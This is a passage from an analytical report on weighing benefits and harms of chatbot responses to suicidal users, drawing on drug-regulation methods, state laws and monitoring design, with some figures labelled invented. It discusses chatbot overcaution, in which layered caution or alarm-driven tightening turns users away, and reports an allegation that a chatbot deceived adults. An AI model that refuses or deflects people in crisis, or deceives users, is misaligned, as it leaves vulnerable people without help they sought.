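In the invented example, the developer would choose B now. If it could learn B's true death rate, it would switch to A in the 28% of cases where the rate was above 27.9. Learning the rate would add an average of 0.0088 points to the score, as much as preventing 0.88 deaths per 100,000 people.

Measuring relief would help this decision less than measuring deaths. Even if the figure for B had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, learning the true value would add only 0.0016 points. But a trial needs far fewer people to compare relief than to compare deaths, so a study of relief could still be the better choice.

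If the developer keeps option A while it studies B, it also gives up B's expected lead of 0.029 points each month, which is more than three times the monthly gain from perfect information. After a six-month wait, the study's answer would have to stay useful for about 20 months to make up the loss. If the developer instead gave each option to half its users during the study, about 10 months would be enough. Both periods are long when the developer may replace the model several times a year.

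Health economists call the first approach "only in research" and the second "approval with research". *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* favours waiting when a decision is difficult or costly to reverse, or when approval would make it harder to collect the data. A developer can reverse a response policy within hours, but can't reverse a death that occurs while the policy is in use. The concern about data collection applies more directly, because moving every user to option B would leave nobody to compare them with. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, adds that uncertainty makes postponing an irreversible rollout more valuable, but can also make a pilot with limited losses more valuable.

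In *Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty*, Dijk, Krijkamp and colleagues (2024) re-examined decisions on antibody drugs for patients in hospital with COVID-19. In January 2021, pooled trials with 2,339 patients suggested that the drugs cut deaths by 19%, though the result was not statistically significant. Value-of-information analysis favoured approving the drugs while research continued. The researchers estimated the expected loss from restricting them to research in January 2021 at about $16 billion in health and costs. The FDA authorised emergency use of one of the drugs that June.

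The largest loss in the study came from releasing early. A rule based only on the pooled death rates would have approved the drugs, alongside further research, after the first few small trials, with an expected loss of up to $269 billion, compared with at most $2 billion for value-of-information analysis. Dijk and colleagues admit that this comparison favours their method, because they judged every approach against a version of the same analysis with hindsight. They also warn that the method is poor at detecting bias or predicting unforeseen events, two of the developer's main worries.

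Evidence is worth less the later it arrives, so a quick, rough study can be more useful than a slow, exact one. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* reached this conclusion about tests for toxic chemicals. For a chatbot, a two-month survey of whether users reached human help may be more useful than a two-year study of deaths that ends when the model is no longer in use.

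### How much risk to accept

Two assessors can agree on the data, the weights and the probabilities and still disagree about whether a 72% chance is good enough. In the EMA's version of PrOACT-URL, assessors first judge the balance of benefits and harms, then how far uncertainty reduces it, and then how much risk the decision maker should tolerate for this product. They must justify that tolerance, for example by citing a rare disease, an unmet need or a plan for managing the risk. IMI PROTECT's natalizumab team skipped the risk tolerance step because it treated the case as a stand-alone exercise.

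The history of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, shows how much this judgement can matter. After evidence emerged that it might harm the heart, European regulators suspended it in 2010, while American regulators kept it available under restrictions. Vamvourellis and colleagues report that the drug regained full approval in the United States in 2013, after a study found it as safe as other diabetes drugs. The European regulators didn't have that study in 2010, so its result doesn't prove they were wrong to suspend the drug.

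Stating risk tolerance separately also stops assessors from counting their caution more than once. Caution about being wrong should affect only the probability they require that a policy is better. A nervous panel member might otherwise raise the weight on deaths, choose a pessimistic death rate and then demand a 90% probability that B is better. Each step may seem prudent, but together they could rule out any policy that keeps talking to the user.

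In its instructions, the EMA assumes that uncertainty reduces the benefit-risk balance. A developer that applies this reduction only to option B will favour option A by default.

### Expected value, worst case and precaution

Suppose experts think B's death rate could be anywhere from 10 to 40 per 100,000, and A's is 20. The table gives the additive scores.

| Invented figures | B's death rate is 10 | B's death rate is 25 | B's death rate is 40 |
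|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Option B | 0.690 | 0.540 | 0.390 |

Under an expected-value rule, the developer chooses the option with the highest average score, which is B. The best argument for this rule is that the developer makes many such decisions, for millions of people, and the rule gives the best total result if the estimates are sound. It also gives the same weight to people harmed by caution as to people harmed by boldness. But the probabilities it depends on may be guesses.

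Under a worst-case rule, assessors compare each option's worst plausible result, and here they would choose A. The rule suits decisions where nobody can estimate the probabilities and a single mistake could reach every user at once, as a faulty update can. But the answer depends on whose worst case the assessors have imagined, and the table includes no bad case for A. If being turned away could push A's death rate above 32, they would choose B under the same rule. They would also choose B if they wanted to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between the chosen option and the one that would have been best. That gap could reach 0.179 points for A and at most 0.121 for B.

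A precautionary rule requires anyone who wants to introduce a possible cause of serious, irreversible harm to show first that it is safe. If the chatbot currently follows option A, it would stay with A. The moral case for the rule is strong here, because users in crisis have not agreed to take the risk and the company may profit from longer conversations. But if the chatbot currently follows option C, a strict version of the rule would keep C, the policy with the most deaths, until someone proved that A or B was safe. The rule works better when it applies to every option, including the existing one, though it may then reject them all.

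Expected value seems the best starting point for choosing between A and B, because people could die under either option, so neither is a safe default. The developer should also check the worst case for failures that could affect everyone at once.

### Whether the numbers give false precision

Critics can fairly object that this arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. A score of 0.540 has three decimal places, but nobody has measured the death rate, the number of people who feel dismissed or the weights. Putting a distribution around a guess can make this problem worse, because "72%" sounds like the result of a study. A company could also adjust its assumptions until its preferred policy scored highest, and few outsiders would take the time to find out how. Vamvourellis and colleagues, who build such models, accept that complex decisions can't always be reduced to one number, especially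 under uncertainty.

The FDA has also been wary of using a quantitative formula. Citeline's *Benefit-Risk Math* reported in 2019 that large drug companies had pressed the agency to adopt one for more than a decade, but that the agency had kept its basic approach.

Defenders reply that nobody has to believe the score. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* (Suzumura, Bortoluzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as support for a decision, not algorithms that make it automatically. A model may show only which guess the decision depends on. In the invented example, that guess is whether B causes more than about eight extra deaths per 100,000 compared with A. An assessor who wrote "the benefits of continued conversation appear to outweigh the risks" would be relying on the same guess, but readers could not see or dispute it.

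This reply is convincing only if the developer publishes the break-even points, rounds them, and marks which inputs are guesses. A critic can use evidence to challenge the claim that "B is better unless it causes more than about eight extra deaths per 100,000", but not the claim that "B scores 0.540". The developer should also let critics rerun the model with different rows, because adding back the row for non-fatal attempts could reverse the answer, and varying the existing figures would not show this.

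## Release conditions, monitoring and reassessment

In the invented example, option B scores slightly higher than option A, but the developer doesn't know whether B is safer. Drug regulators often have this kind of doubt. They usually approve the drug on conditions, keep collecting evidence and revise the decision if the evidence changes. The developer can adopt option B in the same way.

### Conditions in place of a yes or no

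The table lists the FDA's main tools for managing risk and uncertainty, with the nearest equivalent for a response policy.

| Tool | What it does for a drug | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited indication | Restricts approval to patients for whom the benefits outweigh the risks | Option B only for adults, and only in languages and countries where the developer has tested it |
| Boxed warning | Puts the most serious risks at the top of the label | A notice to users, app builders and clinicians |
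| Required studies | Makes the company answer open questions after approval | A randomised comparison of options A and B, with a public deadline |
| Restricted distribution | Lets only registered doctors and pharmacies supply the drug | None for most users |
| Periodic benefit-risk report | Reviews new evidence on benefits and harms together | The same report, but more often |
| Withdrawal | Takes the drug off the market | A return to an earlier policy; none for downloaded models |

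A boxed warning is much less effective in a chat window, because a user might first see it just after disclosing suicidal thoughts and take it as a rejection. It would be more useful in the documentation for companies that build apps on the model, since they can still choose a different model.

The FDA can order a company to run a study, but a developer that assesses its own policy can only promise publicly to run one. If the developer misses its deadline, an outside panel should decide what happens next, because option A is not a safe default either.

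Restricted distribution of drugs has no real equivalent for chatbots, because a chatbot has no prescriber. A developer could reserve long conversations for users who have named a trusted contact, but this would exclude people who have nobody to name, and they may need these conversations most.

A company can't recall a model that it has published for anyone to download, so it needs stronger evidence before it releases one.

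### What companies do now

Saltz and Leibowicz compiled the safeguards that six companies had published by February 2026.

| Company | Published safeguards, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Adults only; a classifier for suicide and self-harm triggers a banner with crisis resources |
| DeepSeek | No published safety framework |
| Google | Filters for dangerous content, including self-harm; parental controls |
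| Meta | Filters and banners that app builders can switch on; a separate approach for teenagers |
| OpenAI | Protections for teenagers; hotline details; grounding exercises, which direct attention to the user's surroundings |
| xAI | Crisis resources, reportedly shown inconsistently; a mode for children |

The companies were less clear about how they detect a crisis and judge whether their response works. Outsiders can therefore see which safeguards exist but not how well they protect people.

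Some companies sent apparent emergencies to human reviewers, but Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that alerted the police about a suicidal user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that, to respect users' privacy, it did not alert the police in such cases. It later added Trusted Contact, which can alert a friend or relative the user has chosen instead.

A California bill proposed a much stricter form of human review. As the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described it in April, the chatbot would pause after a credible sign of crisis, and the company could not end the pause until a human moderator had read the message in context and decided what to do. The company could not present the pause as a punishment, a rule that might make users feel less rejected.

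The pause could still leave a suicidal person waiting alone. Roughly 1.35 million people a week may show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT. If each needed one five-minute review, OpenAI would need about 2,800 full-time moderators. With fewer moderators, the pauses would get longer and the policy would become option A with a delay.

### What the law requires

American states have mostly required companies to have a crisis protocol, without asking whether it does more good than harm. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by September. All 12 require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

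New York's law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), is typical. It requires anyone who provides an AI companion to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and for referring the user to a crisis service. Option C would not meet this requirement. Options A and B would, although they treat the user very differently after the referral.

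Oregon's law comes closer to addressing whether a policy works. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the company must offer further intervention based on "clinical best practices and expertise". That presumably rules out just repeating a phone number, but the law doesn't require the company to measure what happens to the user.

On 28 October 2026, New York added a law for minors that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 categories of chatbot features for under-18s, including some that encourage self-harm or build emotional dependency. Companies must use several methods to check age, at least one of which doesn't need a government ID (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The state can seek up to $25,000 for a violation (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026), and penalties could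 include shutting down the chatbot (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

California has gone furthest towards a formal assessment. From July 2027, Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) say the law's definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

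The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company to evaluate the risks of physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination, then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks it finds. It does not require the company to estimate the benefits or what the child might lose because of those measures.

As a safeguard, the law by default limits a child's use of a companion chatbot to one hour at a time and two hours a day. This may well prevent some dependence, but the law makes no exception for a child who is talking about suicide when the hour ends. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the same limits to everyone, so an adult in crisis could be cut off too. A benefit-risk assessment would have to count that interruption as a harm and compare it with the dependence that the limit prevents.

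The California law allows exceptions to its parental alert requirement, which some coverage doesn't make clear. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat may instead connect the child directly to a crisis line. The company also doesn't have to alert a parent if this could put the child in serious danger, which protects children who are afraid of their parents.

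European law requires companies to weigh benefits against harms, but only for medical products. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients, and makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must update that judgement regularly. Software counts as a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot normally falls outside the regulation.

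The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose chatbots but has no such test. It requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI, and bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, which can include risks to public health. None of these duties would determine whether a developer should choose option A or B.

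### What to count, and out of how many

After release, the developer needs to know whether option B performs as expected. The FDA's advisory committee thought monitoring should mirror the evidence collected before release, so the effects table is a good starting point for choosing what to monitor.

| What to count | Out of | How |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies and harmful omissions | Conversations with a disclosure | Clinicians read a random sample |
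| Missed disclosures | Conversations that the detection system did not flag | Another model searches for likely misses, and people read those and a random sample |
| False alarms | Conversations that the system flagged | Clinicians read a random sample |
| Human help, relief, feeling dismissed, lost human contact | Users who disclosed and agreed to later contact | Surveys after one day and 30 days |
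| Silence after an earlier disclosure | Users who disclosed and came back | Logs, with a survey to find out why |
| Suicide attempts and deaths | Users who agreed to let researchers trace their records | Health and death records |

A count of crisis referrals is hard to interpret without the right denominator. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. That number could double because a chatbot gained users, detected more disclosures or wrongly flagged more people who were not in crisis, such as novelists. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Comparing detections with referrals would at least have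 let the public check whether the chatbot referred the people it identified.

Even the number of detected disclosures is an unreliable denominator for the rate of bad replies, because it depends on the detection system. If an update makes the system miss veiled messages, which the chatbot also handles badly, those conversations disappear from the count and the share of bad replies among the rest falls. The developer can notice this only if someone also reads conversations that the system did not flag.

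### Who reads the conversations

Automated detection produces many false alarms, so the developer has to decide which conversations people should read. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a safety layer that checks each message for risk and tells the chatbot how to respond. The layer flagged 92% of the simulated conversations that psychologists considered risky and correctly left 85% of the safe ones unflagged.

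If the layer did equally well on a million real conversations about emotional problems, 5% of them risky, it would flag 46,000 risky conversations and 142,500 safe ones, so about three in four flags would be false alarms. A second model could sort these flags by urgency, but clinicians should read a random sample from every level, or they would not find the risky conversations it ranked too low.

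The developer should tell users in advance that people may read their conversations, because some will feel betrayed and stop disclosing if they find out later. The developer should remove names before review except when it may need to contact someone. Reviewers will also need support, since they will spend their days reading about suicide.

### How users and families report harm

Families also need a way to report what happened to people whom logs and surveys miss. Adam's Law requires companies to set up a public channel where anyone can report a child safety incident, and the state attorney general must open a separate one by 2028. New York's new law creates a public website for complaints about possible violations.

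A website for reporting legal violations will miss some kinds of harm. A user who felt dismissed after a referral has no violation to report, because the law requires the referral. The developer's own form should therefore cover refusals as well as dangerous replies, and relatives without an account should be able to use it. It should also let people report whether the chatbot helped, since developers can't tell from reports of harm alone that an update has removed a benefit.

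The developer should preserve the conversation as soon as it receives a serious report. In certain cases, Adam's Law requires companies to keep records of a child's serious self-harm or risk of it for at least three years.

### Thresholds set in advance

The developer should decide before release which results would make it change the policy, because afterwards it will have a financial reason to explain away bad results. The break-even points from the sensitivity analysis can be used as outer limits. In the invented example, option A would become the better choice if the share of B's users who felt dismissed rose from 8% to 23.3%, or if the share who reached human help fell from 15% to 11.6%. A monthly survey with 1,000 replies would measure either share to within about two percentage points, so it could detect both changes.

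The developer should recalculate the whole score each month rather than wait for one figure to reach its limit, since several smaller changes could together make option A the better choice. It should also keep a random group of consenting users on option A for comparison. If more people felt dismissed under both options, the cause would probably be something other than option B.

Harmful replies need to be caught quickly, but checking more often causes more false alarms. If a developer checks every week and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. The developer can lower that chance by setting a stricter threshold for raising an alarm at each weekly check.

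Suppose clinicians read 10,000 conversations with a disclosure each week and normally find 15 harmful replies (these figures are invented). If the developer sets an alarm to go off only when clinicians find 29 or more in a week, chance alone will set it off in about 4% of years. If an update doubled the rate of harmful replies, the alarm would have a 60% chance of going off in the first week and an 84% chance within two. The developer should still investigate immediately if a single reply gives out dangerous information, whatever the weekly total.

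The plan should state each limit and what the developer will do when it is reached. At a lower limit, the developer might investigate and stop adding users to option B. At a higher one, it might return to an earlier version within hours, or switch to option A if the fault lay in the policy itself. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the number of users should have the authority to take these actions, including at night and on weekends.

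### Counting lost benefits

If every alarm concerns harmful replies, the developer can always stop the alarms by making the model say less. After a few years of this, option B could turn into option A without anyone deciding that it should. The plan therefore also needs triggers that require the developer to relax the policy, such as a sharp rise in the share of users who feel dismissed or who return but no longer disclose.

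Reviewers can also look for overreaction in the conversations themselves. Areias and colleagues had psychologists sort responses to risk into four groups: proper escalation, too little, too much and none. With the safety layer, the estimated share of proper responses from the model Qwen3.5-27B rose from 28.3% to 87.5%, while overreactions rose from 6.5% to 8.1%. A test that counted only missed risks would have missed this small increase in overreactions. Most of the team works for Sword Health, a health technology company, and the users were simulated, so the developer has more reason to adopt their categories than to rely on their results.

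Periodic reports should also cover both benefits and risks. The FDA accepts a report format for drugs that includes new evidence on both, and expects companies to report a potentially serious safety concern promptly rather than wait for the next report. A chatbot developer could publish such a report every three months, since a yearly one might describe a model no longer in use.

### When the model changes

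A new model can follow the same written policy and still treat users differently. In comparisons by Nepal and colleagues, newer versions stopped recommending outside help sooner than the versions they replaced. The developer must therefore assess each new version, but can reuse parts of earlier assessments.

| Part of the assessment | What to do for a new version |
|---|---|
| Decision, options and value tree | Reuse, unless the product has a new use or reviewers have found a new kind of harm |
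| Evidence on suicide and existing care | Reuse, and update on a fixed schedule |
| Weights | Reuse if the new results still fall within the old scales |
| Tests of what the model writes | Repeat in full |
| Results for users | Use as a starting estimate with a wider range, and replace with new surveys |
| Thresholds and reporting channels | Reuse, but recalculate the break-even points |

The panel would have to reconsider the weights if, for example, a new version made 60% of users feel dismissed, because the invented scale only runs from 0 to 40%.

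Adam's Law lets a company use a single assessment for a set of comparable chatbots, but requires a new one when an update "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs. This is reasonable in principle, but the company can't know whether performance has changed until it has tested the update. It should run the same tests on every version and use the results to decide how much more work is needed.

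Those tests should use the product that people talk to. In a comment to the FDA, researchers from Stanford's AI institute and two other universities noted that outside evaluators usually test the version offered to programmers (Stanford HAI, 2025). The public version changes often and may have a memory or a chosen personality, so the results may not apply to it. The researchers want companies to give evaluators access to the public version.

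A separate safety layer may carry over from one model to another. Areias and colleagues' layer also raised the estimated share of proper responses from GPT-5-chat, from 62.9% to 88.5%. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5-chat started far apart and finished at almost the same level, which suggests that the layer accounted for much of their final performance. But the layer made Qwen3.5-27B warmer and more supportive, and it didn't clearly do the same for GPT-5-chat, so the developer would still have to test each combination of layer and model.

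By releasing each version gradually, the developer can also limit the damage from a fault that its tests miss. In the earlier invented example, a faulty update reached 1.35 million people and caused about 1,350 extra deaths in a month. If only 1% of them had received it during that month, it would have caused about 14 extra deaths. This helps only if the developer can detect the fault in the smaller group, so it should survey and review that group more heavily.

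### Who should do the assessment

The company has the data and can change the policy, but it also has the most obvious conflict of interest. Longer conversations may bring it more revenue, which favours options B and C. Fear of lawsuits favours A, because a user whom the chatbot turned away has much less to sue over. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

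A regulator doesn't profit from allowing or restricting these conversations, but it has a reason to prefer restrictions because people will blame it for a death that follows a conversation it allowed, and hardly ever for one that follows a refusal. It also depends on companies for data and may need months to assess a model that its developer replaces within weeks.

An independent panel can include clinicians, statisticians and people who have been suicidal, but its members have their own interests. Some clinicians may see chatbots as competitors, and a panel paid by a company may want to be hired again. One version of the audit rules in Adam's Law forbids financial ties between the company and its auditor, as well as payments that depend on the audit's result. That version applies only if a separate bill, AB 1405, does not take effect. It still lets the company choose its auditor, so a lenient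 auditor may get more work.

The California audits are also narrower than a benefit-risk assessment. An auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and describes how the company tested its safeguards, but doesn't judge whether children are better off. The first audits are due by 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

The Stanford comment proposes a trusted outside evaluator, modelled on the US government institute that tests face recognition systems. Companies submit their systems, and the institute runs the same tests on all of them. Such an evaluator would make scores comparable, but somebody would still have to decide how much added relief justifies a given increase in risk.

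The best arrangement is probably for the company to supply the data and run the product, an outside evaluator to repeat the main tests, and an independent panel to set the weights and thresholds and write the conclusion. A levy on all large chatbot companies could pay for the panel, so that no company could choose or dismiss its members. A regulator would need the power to demand data and enforce the thresholds, because companies could easily ignore a panel that can only advise. Until a law creates such a system, a company could set up a weaker version by appointing panel members for fixed terms and promising to publish their conclusions unedited.

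### What to publish

Under Adam's Law, the public will see a high-level summary of each audit, while the attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause. That protects trade secrets, but a benefit-risk assessment needs to be more open because much of it is value judgement that outsiders are entitled to dispute.

The developer should publish the response policy, the effects table, the weights with the panel's reasons, the break-even points and the monitoring results with their denominators. It should also publish the thresholds before release and report every time a result crosses one, including when it decides not to act. It should withhold users' conversations and the exact wording that the detection system looks for, since people could avoid that wording to hide a crisis. The outside evaluator should see both under strict confidentiality, because otherwise nobody independent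 could check the figures.
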